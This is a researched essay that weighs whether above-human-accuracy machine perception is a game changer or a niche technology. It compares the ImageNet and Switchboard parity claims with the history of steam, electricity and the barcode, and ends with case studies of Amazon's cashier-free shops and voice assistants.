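# Machine perception above human accuracy: game changer or niche technology?

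## What "above human level" means and how to judge whether it matters

Machine perception is software that turns images, sound or other signals into labels or text, such as "tumour" for a patch on a scan, "pedestrian" for a shape in a video frame, or a transcript for a phone call. The simplest form is classification, which assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories. Since the early 2010s most such software has used neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed the network examples that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The trained network then scores every category for a new picture and outputs the one with the highest score. Speech recognition is harder to set up because the output is a string of words. The software combines evidence about which sounds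 occurred with learned statistics about which words tend to follow one another.

Between 2015 and 2017, several research teams announced that their systems had reached or passed human parity, meaning that a machine's error rate on a test equalled that of people on the same test. Forecasts of major change followed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, expected near-perfect speech recognition to change how people use their devices. How much can be concluded from the announcements depends first on how the teams measured the machines and the people.

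### Images: the ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, researchers ran a yearly contest using 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures from the collection. Every team could train on the same pictures, and the organisers scored the entries on 100,000 others whose labels they kept secret. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the recorded label was not among the software's five guesses. The contest allowed five guesses because a photograph of a desk may show a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, while the record names just one of them.

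The human error rate of about 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest. They built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each, and had a person choose five categories. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 at roughly one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. A second practised on 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet" and that the job took a lot of learning about dog breeds.

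"Human level" on ImageNet therefore means one diligent person. More than a third of his errors came from fine distinctions between species or breeds, and about a quarter from forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same pictures and failed more often than he did on small or thin objects and on photographs with colour filters. When Russakovsky and colleagues counted a picture as correct if either of their two annotators had it right, the human error fell to 2.4% on the 204 pictures that both had labelled, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

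In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. A Google paper, *Batch Normalization* (2015), followed with 4.82%. Both results are within the human figure's margin of error, which is about 1.1 percentage points either way because the figure comes from a sample of 1,500 pictures. Later results are outside it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning errors of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The Microsoft team warned that a better score on this dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Their system got 49% of letter openers wrong, and they noted that it still failed on pictures that people find easy, such as those that require an understanding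 of context.

Researchers still use the pictures, usually allowing a system one guess per picture. In a 2026 comparison by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the best system matched the recorded label 91.3% of the time. The team also relabelled the 50,000 pictures in the public test set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures fitted more than one category. Small differences between top systems therefore no longer mean much.

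### Speech: the Switchboard calls

For speech the usual measure is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript made by people, counts the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the added words (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The best-known test used Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic such as sport or politics. A companion set, CallHome, contains calls between friends and relatives, who talk more casually.

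Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% on such calls. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft traced that number to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. They added the test calls to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription contractor, without comment. One transcriber typed each passage and a second corrected it. Their combined error rate on Switchboard was 5.9%. Microsoft announced that its system had matched that rate, and the revised paper reports 5.8% for the system.

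IBM researchers thought a 5.9% error rate looked high for people. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) made their own measurement with the transcription firm Appen. Three transcribers worked independently, listening to each passage three or four times, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%. IBM's system had a rate of 5.5%, a record at the time but still worse than the best transcriber's. Five months later, a second Microsoft paper, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017), reported 5.1% for its system.

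| Word error rate | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
|---|---|---|
| People, measured by Microsoft, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best transcriber, measured by IBM, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft system, August 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |

The human error rate changed because the second group of transcribers worked more carefully. Earlier work on a related set of calls had found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription, so "parity" depends on how carefully the humans transcribe. It also depends on which calls are tested. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training recordings, which helps a machine that has learned their voices. They called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

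The record error rate on Switchboard kept falling. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports a word error rate of 2.3% for an IBM research system and 4.3% for the best of four paid human services, after a linguist corrected the reference transcripts and some scoring rules were changed. Attention has since shifted to broader collections, such as the public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the ranking's leading systems average about 4.4% in late 2026, with around 2% on speech read aloud and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech.

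### Why a test score is a poor guide to usefulness

A test score is an average over the inputs the test's makers collected, and users bring different ones. For Whisper large-v3, a widely used speech model from OpenAI, *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) reports an error rate of 2.2% on read audiobooks and 65.3% on air-traffic control speech (counted in characters, not words). Two products with similar scores can also fail on different inputs. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), two dictation systems had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English, but 34.7% and 8.8% when the same speaker whispered. One voice is thin evidence for ranking products, but in this test the quiet-room score did not predict the whispered one. Microsoft and IBM knew about the problem in 2017. Microsoft's post announcing its 5.1% error rate listed noisy rooms,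 distant microphones and accents as unsolved, and IBM's press release (2017) included a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that standard tests can hide the complexity of real data.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Harrington and colleagues give the example of "I was at home", which a machine may transcribe as "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". Each version has one error in four words, a word error rate of 25%, but only the second would do no harm in a police interview. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 transcription systems on recordings of people reading out 300 workplace passages full of order numbers, amounts, addresses and commands. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, got every such value right in 50.3% of the recordings. The best systems did so in 68.7%, and one of them had a word error rate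 of 5.9%, so a buyer who looked only at word error rate would have picked the wrong product for this job.

Rare targets cause a different difficulty, which catches out even people who work with statistics. Two measures describe a detector. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. The base rate is how common true cases are among the items it examines. Suppose a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity examines a million items, and one item in a thousand is a true case:

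| | True cases | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system finds 990 of the 1,000 cases, but it also raises 9,990 false alarms, because 1% of a very large number of harmless items is still a lot of items. Only 990 of 10,980 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate *b*:

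share of alarms that are right = (*b* × sensitivity) / (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity))

If one item in ten were a true case, the same system would be right in about 92% of its alarms. At one in a thousand, it would need a specificity of about 99.9% for even half its alarms to be right. Plain accuracy is useless here because a program that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9% of the items, compared with 99% for the detector. This problem did not arise in the ImageNet contest because its test set had about a hundred pictures of every category, so none was rare.

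A 9% hit rate can still be useful. Someone looking for the thousand cases has to check 10,980 items instead of a million, and misses only ten cases. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after an item is flagged.

### Recognising, deciding and acting

Recognising something is usually the first step of a job. Somebody then has to decide what to do and do it, and is often accountable for the result. Identifying a tumour, for example, does not settle whether to operate. Sometimes the later steps follow so directly that a machine can take all of them, as when a mail program moves a message to the spam folder, but more often they require other information, other equipment or a person with the authority to act.

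The example above shows why the decision cannot rest on a better error rate alone. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true case and *C* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if 990 × *B* is greater than 9,990 × *C*, which means the benefit must be roughly ten times the harm. A bank that texts a customer to confirm a payment easily meets this condition. A police force that arrests people because of a camera match may not, and most of the harm falls on the people it arrests. *B* and *C* depend on laws, contracts and professional judgement, and they differ between users of the same software.

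The split also matters for the economics. If recognising takes up a fifth of a worker's day, a machine that does it perfectly and for free saves that fifth. The machine replaces the worker only if other people or machines can take over the rest of the work.

### What would count as a game changer

Economists call a technology that alters a whole economy a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives such a technology three properties. First, many sectors use it. Second, it keeps improving, so its cost falls and new uses become worthwhile. Third, it makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it, and their inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology itself. This third property separates a general-purpose technology from a merely popular product. The paper's contemporary example is the electronic circuit. Banks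 took up computers early because accounting already looked like computing, but few people would have thought of the fuel mixture in a car engine as a computing problem until circuits became cheap enough to control it.

On that basis, machine perception, or one use of it, is a game changer if it meets all three criteria, or if it reorganises a large sector, such as health care, retail or road transport, so that its work, firms or products look different. It is important in one sector if it measurably changes costs, output or quality there but leaves the sector's organisation mostly as it was. It is niche if it works and has paying users, but its disappearance would barely change any sector's figures. None of these labels refers to accuracy, so a very accurate system can be niche. A mediocre one can be important if there is plenty of work for it and its mistakes do little harm.

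### How large can the gain be?

A rule from growth accounting gives a first estimate. Economists call it Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. In words, when a technology makes some activity cheaper, the economy's output rises by roughly the share of costs that the activity accounts for, multiplied by the proportion saved on it:

ΔY / Y ≈ *s* × *c*

Here *Y* is output, ΔY is the increase in output from the same labour and capital, *s* is the share of all costs affected and *c* is the fraction of those costs saved. (Hulten's original version applies to industries and weights each one by its sales divided by total output.) If perception software can take over tasks that make up 1% of costs, and saves 30% on them, output rises by about 0.3%. This is a one-time gain, and spread over ten years of adoption it adds 0.03% a year, too little to notice in national statistics.

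In this formula, a lower error rate raises output only by increasing the saving or the number of tasks that machines can do. If *s* is small, the product is small at any error rate, so the share of wages that employers pay for visual tasks matters as much as any test result. The saving must also be net of the cost of checking. Among the transcription services that Faria and colleagues compared in 2022, one human service charged $1.25 a minute and one machine service charged 4.8 cents, a saving of 96%. If an editor then has to correct the machine's transcript at half the cost of the original human work, the saving drops to 46%.

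Hulten's theorem is an approximation, and it holds best for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. It leaves out a good deal:

- **New uses.** At a few cents a minute, people transcribe meetings that nobody would have paid $1.25 a minute to transcribe. A cost share measured beforehand misses them, and a wholly new product starts with a cost share of zero.
- **Complementary change**, meaning the new equipment, rules, skills and organisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Firms bear these costs early and see the gains late. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that the makers of a general-purpose technology and its users each tend to invest too little, because part of the return on their inventions goes to the other side.
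- **Consumer surplus**, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A free voice assistant or photo search adds little to measured output even if people like it.
- **Harm and distribution.** A wrongful arrest does not appear in *s* or *c*, and neither does the question of who loses a job.

For a narrow tool, these omissions are usually small and the formula gives a fair estimate. For a general-purpose technology, the first two can be larger than everything the formula includes, but anyone who relies on them should be able to name the new uses or the reorganised firms.

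### Four questions for each case

1. **How accurate is the machine in real use?** The evidence has to come from the inputs, the base rates and the kinds of error that users actually meet. Results from a standard test are a weak substitute.
2. **What else had to be in place?** Candidates include sensors, data, changes in the law, insurance, staff to check the output, and somebody willing to take responsibility for acting on it.
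3. **How much work or spending does it touch?** Economists call the share of tasks or wages that a technology could in principle affect its exposure. That figure ignores cost, so it sets an upper limit, and the amount of work that is worth automating at current prices is often much smaller.
4. **What measurably changed?** Good evidence is something that people counted before and after, such as prices, employment, waiting times, deaths or losses to fraud, ideally with a comparison group that did not have the technology. Sales and user numbers show only that people adopted it.

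## Steam, electricity and the barcode as comparisons

Steam power and electricity are the standard historical examples of a general-purpose technology, and economic historians have estimated how much each added to growth. The barcode was a smaller invention, but like machine perception, it let machines tell one object from another.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to British output per worker between 1760 and 1910. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, used growth accounting, which splits growth into parts with different sources. Steam could contribute in two ways. Workers got more steam power to work with, and each unit of that power became cheaper to supply:

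steam's contribution to yearly growth = (*k* × *h*) + *v*

Here *k* is the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, *h* is the yearly growth in steam horsepower per worker, and *v* is the yearly saving from cheaper power as a share of national output.

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, *k* was 2.2% and *h* was 3.9% a year, so more engines added about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, the saving came to about £38 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 points a year, which brings the total for stationary engines to 0.14. Crafts made a similar estimate for railways, which ran entirely on steam, and added the two together.

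| Percentage points added to yearly growth | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

For sixty years after Watt's patent, steam had almost no effect on the growth of the British economy. In the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004) dates the peak effect to about a hundred years after the invention, and even then it was modest. Measured the same way, computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists were complaining that computers did nothing for productivity. Compounded over the 150 years in the table, though, steam's yearly contributions raised output per worker by about 23%, and three quarters of that gain came after 1850.

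The main reason for the delay was cost. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and for many users a water wheel was cheaper. Britain did not have as much steam power as water power until 1830. Engineers knew that high-pressure engines would burn less coal, but most mills could not run them economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. The cost then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

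Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other activities, such as larger factories or cheaper shipping. He argues that these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had designed the famous textile machines for other forms of power, and probably larger afterwards. Including them would therefore strengthen the finding that steam's main effect came late. However, the method overstates steam's contribution by counting all the growth from investment in engines, although the owners would otherwise have invested at least some of the money elsewhere. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites a stricter estimate by the historian G. N. von Tunzelmann that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

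### Electricity

Electric motors were a good product decades before they changed factories. The economic historian Paul David made this delay well known around 1990, when he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned all day, however few machines were working, and that a breakdown could stop an entire room or factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another layout would have suited the flow of work better.

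Factories began using electric motors in 1883, but most owners initially changed only the power source. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owners could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change. The next arrangement was group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. This reduced friction and let idle clusters stop, but it still tied machines to a shaft.

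The larger change was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that these savings in space, equipment and handling were worth far more than the savings in energy.

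Factories took more than forty years to adopt electric motors. Figures compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing* imply that these motors made up about 5% of American factory horsepower in 1899 and 25% in 1909. David and Wright put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Replacing a working factory rarely paid, so owners mostly waited until they needed a new one. Electricity also had to get cheaper, which happened after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced small generators in individual plants.

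Productivity jumped only in the last of these decades. Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 0.5% a year in American manufacturing between 1899 and 1919, and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found this acceleration in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Higher wages were another common cause. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. To separate the effects, David and Wright compared industries and found that those that adopted unit drive more widely also sped up more. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used this comparison to attribute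 2.4 of the 5.3 percentage points to unit drive. The comparison is not an experiment, so industries that were building new factories anyway may have gained for other reasons too.

Still, the estimate roughly indicates the value of the reorganisation. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so 2.4 points there is about 0.7 points overall. Everything else that electricity contributed in the 1920s, including the new equipment and the falling cost of power, came to about 0.3 points. An economist in 1900 who had multiplied the cost of factory power by the likely saving, as in Hulten's theorem, would have missed most of the eventual gain.

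### The productivity J-curve

The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) offer an explanation that would apply to any general-purpose technology. To use such a technology, firms need to make other changes, such as developing new processes and training staff. This work creates something valuable for the firm, but national statistics mostly don't count it as output because nobody sells it.

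Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For one year, ten of them stop making units and reorganise the business around a new technology. Statisticians still count 100 workers but only 90 units, so productivity appears to fall by 10%, although the ten workers were building a better-organised firm. The next year all 100 work in production, and the new organisation lets them make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the gain because the figures leave out the work that went into the reorganisation. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, like a letter J.

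To estimate the hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned to share prices. In their model a firm's market value is the sum of its assets, each multiplied by what investors will pay for a dollar of it:

*V* = λ₁*K*₁ + λ₂*K*₂ + …

Here *V* is the firm's value, each *K* is the amount of one kind of asset, such as computers or buildings, and each λ is the price investors put on it. If firms with an extra dollar of computers are worth several dollars more, investors are presumably also paying for the training and reorganisation that came with the computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted this hidden investment for computer hardware and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, but a high share price can also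 reflect market power or misplaced optimism.

The correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017, which is substantial but still leaves the period weak. In workshop slides, Syverson (2022) showed the falling error rates of the ImageNet contest and then the slow productivity growth of the same years, which had affected 27 of 32 rich countries since 2004. A J-curve for AI could reconcile the two, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effect of AI-related investment on the statistics was still small, though growing. So in the 2010s there was not yet much hidden investment in AI that could produce later gains.

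### The barcode

A barcode avoids the difficult part of machine perception. The manufacturer prints a pattern on a cereal box that a simple scanner can read, so a computer does not need to learn to recognise the box from every angle. The supermarket industry agreed on a common standard, the Universal Product Code, and a shop in Troy, Ohio, installed the first scanner in 1974.

In *Raising the Barcode Scanner* (2012), the economist Emek Basker measured the early effect of scanners on shops. She matched records of which American supermarkets had installed scanners to census data on individual stores from the 1970s and early 1980s, and compared changes in labour productivity at stores with and without them. Scanners raised productivity by about 4.5% on average in the first few years. If wages are a tenth of a shop's sales, that saves less than half a percent of sales. Basker concluded that the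 early gains were small compared with the cost of the equipment.

The gains were larger in stores that sold more packaged goods, because a scanner saves time only on products that carry a code. For everything else, the shop has to add its own label or the cashier has to key in the price. Each manufacturer that printed codes therefore made every scanner more useful, and each new scanner gave manufacturers more reason to print codes. This dependence also slowed early adoption, since each side preferred to wait for the other.

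Basker and Simcoe tracked the barcode's spread by matching confidential census records to the firms that registered for a code. By the end of the 1970s, firms with codes accounted for 60% of employment in the American food and drug industries, where large retailers and manufacturers had cooperated from the beginning. Other industries adopted barcodes when big customers forced them to. The retail chain Kmart began requiring barcodes from its suppliers in 1983, and Walmart did so in 1987.

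Basker and Simcoe compared manufacturers that adopted barcodes with similar firms that had not. Employment at the adopters rose by about 10% in the year after registration and stayed at that level. Total manufacturing employment hardly changed in these years, so most of the increase probably came from business won from competitors and was not a 10% gain for the economy. Adopters also registered more trademarks, a sign of new products, and imports grew faster in industries where more firms used barcodes.

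The large productivity gains in retail came in the 1990s and early 2000s, some twenty to thirty years after the first scan. By then chains used scanners both to speed up the checkout and to track each day's sales in every store, which made it possible to restock automatically, carry more products and run many more shops. The gains came from wider use of the codes and from what firms did with the data. Better recognition cannot explain them, because the barcode could already identify a product almost perfectly in 1974.

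### Amazon's shops without checkouts

In 2018 Amazon opened the first Amazon Go, a convenience store in Seattle that used machine perception in place of a checkout. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* describes the system, called Just Walk Out. Customers scanned a payment method as they came in. Cameras and weight sensors in the shelves tracked what each person took and put back, and the customer left without stopping. Amazon later installed the system in 47 of its larger Fresh supermarkets in the United States and Britain.

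This is a much harder task than reading a barcode. The software has to follow several people at once, identify a product in someone's hand and work out who is holding it, and a mistake means a wrong bill. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that people needed to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said that reviewers checked only a small minority of visits. Amazon has not published what the system costs to run, but each shop needs its own cameras, sensors and computers, and any human reviewers reduce the saving on cashiers.

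In April 2024 Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its American Fresh stores and turned to Dash Carts, trolleys that let customers scan their purchases as they shop. Supermarket customers buy many items, and Just Walk Out did not show them a running total. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its own Go and Fresh shops, 15 Go and 57 Fresh according to Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026). The company said it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion".

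The technology outlasted the shops. In a statement last updated in May 2026, Amazon said Just Walk Out was running at more than 360 sites owned by other companies in five countries, and in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses. The company says that waiting times in one hospital cafeteria fell from 25 minutes to 3, and that visitors to a Toronto sports arena can buy food in 30 seconds. Amazon is selling the system, but its examples make sense, because people in such places buy one or two things and many arrive at once, so queues lead to lost sales or working time. In an ordinary supermarket, the system competes with a barcode scanner that is cheap and almost always right.

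The Fresh stores had mostly stopped using the cameras two years before Amazon's closures, and a grocery chain can fail for many reasons, so the closures do not show that the cameras failed. But after eight years Just Walk Out is a niche product, and it lacks the feature that made barcodes spread. Each code a manufacturer added benefited every shop with a scanner, whereas a new Just Walk Out site does little for other shops except supply more data for training the software.

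### What a long delay can tell us

People who expect a great deal from a new technology often point to steam and electricity when its effects are slow to appear. The comparison shows that a slow start does not rule out a large effect. It gives no reason to expect one, because technologies that never matter also have no visible effect in their first decades. In terms of probability:

odds after a slow start = odds before × (chance of a slow start if the technology will matter / chance of a slow start if it never will)

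If slow starts are almost certain in both cases, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds do not change. The historical examples are also a biased sample. Historians study steam and electricity because they succeeded, and few people write about inventions that were used in a few factories for forty years and then disappeared. David and Wright noticed a related problem in economics, where so many things, from the waterwheel to the laser, had been called general-purpose technologies that history hardly seemed long enough for so many revolutions.

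Continued adoption and new ways of organising work during the delay are better evidence, and all three technologies showed both. Steam horsepower per worker grew by about 4% a year even between 1800 and 1830, when the cost of steam power was not falling. Electric motors went from a twentieth of factory power to half before productivity jumped, and some factories had already rebuilt around them. Barcodes covered most of the food industry within a few years. A technology that has impressed people for ten years without spreading or changing how its users organise work looks more like a niche product than like the electric motor.

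Researchers disagree about how long to expect the delay to last for AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects more than progress in the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case at greater length a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that adoption trails invention by decades where mistakes are dangerous. The history of factory electrification supports them. By 1919 electric motors were a mature product and supplied half of all factory power, but most of the gain was still to come because it depended on new buildings and new ways of working.

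The usual reply is that software spreads faster than motors, because a copy costs almost nothing, an update can reach every user overnight, and millions of people already own the phones and computers it runs on. Past delays give this some support. They were 80 to 100 years for steam, about 40 for electricity and 20 to 30 for the barcode, and Crafts found that computers had raised growth more by 1990 than steam ever did. But three or four hand-picked cases are not enough to establish a trend, and quick copying only shortens the time it takes to get the technology. Walmart could buy scanners in a year, but it took much longer to rebuild its supply chain around the data.

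A bolder version of the reply is that sufficiently capable AI will also do the reorganising, by redesigning processes, writing the connecting software and training the staff. Kapoor and colleagues call the strongest form of this view technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. History cannot settle the question, because earlier technologies such as the steam engine could not redesign a factory themselves. Even such an AI would need people's agreement for some changes, such as a new law or a hospital's acceptance of liability.

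The dispute matters less for some uses of machine perception than for others. A spam filter or a photo search runs on equipment people already have and requires almost no effort from them, so if it has had no visible effect after ten years, the effect is probably small. A driverless taxi needs vehicles, permits, depots and insurance, so ten years without a visible effect is weak evidence about its eventual importance. Whether the fleets are growing and the cost of a ride is falling is more useful evidence.

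## Voice assistants

A voice assistant is software that listens for a spoken request and tries to carry it out. Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa on its Echo loudspeaker in 2014. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, gave the best-known forecast for such products at a trade fair in Sydney. He argued that at 95% accuracy one word in twenty is wrong, which is annoying enough that people seldom use speech. CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition* quotes him saying "99 per cent is a game changer". He expected everyone in the room to go from barely using speech to using it all the time as accuracy rose towards 99.9%.

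### What four percentage points are worth

The forecast depends on how errors add up over a sentence. If the software gets each word right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then a request of *n* words comes through without any error with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Words right | Ten-word command with no error | Fifty-word message with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
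| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Someone who gives a voice assistant ten commands a day, each about ten words long, would get about four faulty transcripts a day at 95% word accuracy and one at 99%. Ng was right that the difference is larger than it sounds. It is larger still for long messages, so accuracy matters much more for dictating letters than for setting a timer.

In practice, errors cluster. Suppose one command in ten comes from a noisy kitchen, where the software gets half the words wrong, and it makes no mistakes anywhere else. Average accuracy is still 95%, but 90% of commands are transcribed perfectly, and people in quiet rooms would not notice if the average rose to 99%.

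Accuracy has since come close to Ng's threshold for speech read aloud, though not for spontaneous talk, but use has not grown as he expected. *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (AppleInsider, 2026) reports that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day. Apple also has just over 2.5 billion devices in use, according to *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026), so the average is about one request per device per day. Many people own several Apple devices and some talk to them a lot, but that average is still far from "all the time".

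### Amazon's plan and its losses

Amazon invested heavily in the idea that people would run their homes and shop by voice. It sold the Echo at or below cost and planned to earn the money back from what owners bought afterwards. The speakers sold very well, and by 2024 there were more than 500 million devices with Alexa.

The most detailed figures on the losses come from internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. Its article, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, reports that Amazon's whole devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, including over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019. Alexa's share of the loss is unknown, because the business also included the profitable Kindle e-readers and Ring doorbells, as well as a home robot called Astro that cost more than $1 billion to develop.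 Business Insider's *Amazon thought Alexa would be the next iPhone* (2022) put the expected loss for 2022 at $10 billion. A photo caption in the article attributes that sum to Alexa alone, but the text attributes it to the division that contained Alexa.

The losses lasted so long partly because Amazon used an internal measure called "downstream impact", which credited each device with part of what its owner later spent at Amazon. This made sense for the Kindle, because people who buy one go on to buy ebooks, but for the Echo it was mostly guesswork, and two teams could both claim the same customer's Prime subscription. Former members of the Alexa shopping team told the Journal that voice orders brought in no meaningful revenue. Amazon replied that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. *Alexa, why is your department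 shrinking?* (Carpenter, 2022) cites a 2020 survey in which 2% of respondents regularly shopped by voice and 63% had no interest in doing so.

Most owners used their voice assistants to play music, set timers and ask about the weather. A former senior Amazon employee told the Journal about a worry that the company had hired 10,000 people and built "a smart timer".

Amazon's pricing explains part of the loss. Apple, by contrast, sold its first smart speaker for $349 and did not depend on later purchases. But Business Insider also reported that Google had moved spending away from its assistant and that Microsoft's Cortana and Samsung's Bixby were "essentially dead". When several large companies fail to earn money from a product that works, it is probably because customers do not want to pay much for what it does.

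### From words to a useful result

After correctly transcribing "order more dishwasher tablets", a voice assistant still has to work out what the speaker wants, connect to a service that can supply it, let the speaker correct mistakes, and spend money in a way the speaker trusts. Alexa lost potential value at each of these steps.

For years Alexa's software consisted of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, as Goldman (2024) describes in *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI*. Such software sorts each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "set a timer", then extracts details such as the number of minutes. A request that fits no intent fails, even if the transcript is perfect. Siri worked similarly, and Pixel Envy's *Sorry Siri* points out that users could discover its limits only by running into them, because a voice product has no menu of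 what it can do. Users responded by asking for less. After nearly 15 years of Siri on the iPhone, Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, wrote that he had learned from its failures to use it only for reminders, timers, music and messages sent while driving.

Connecting voice assistants to other services was as much a commercial problem as a technical one. Amazon opened a store for outside developers' voice apps, called Skills, hoping to repeat the success of the iPhone's app store. Developers lost interest when they found they couldn't make money from them.

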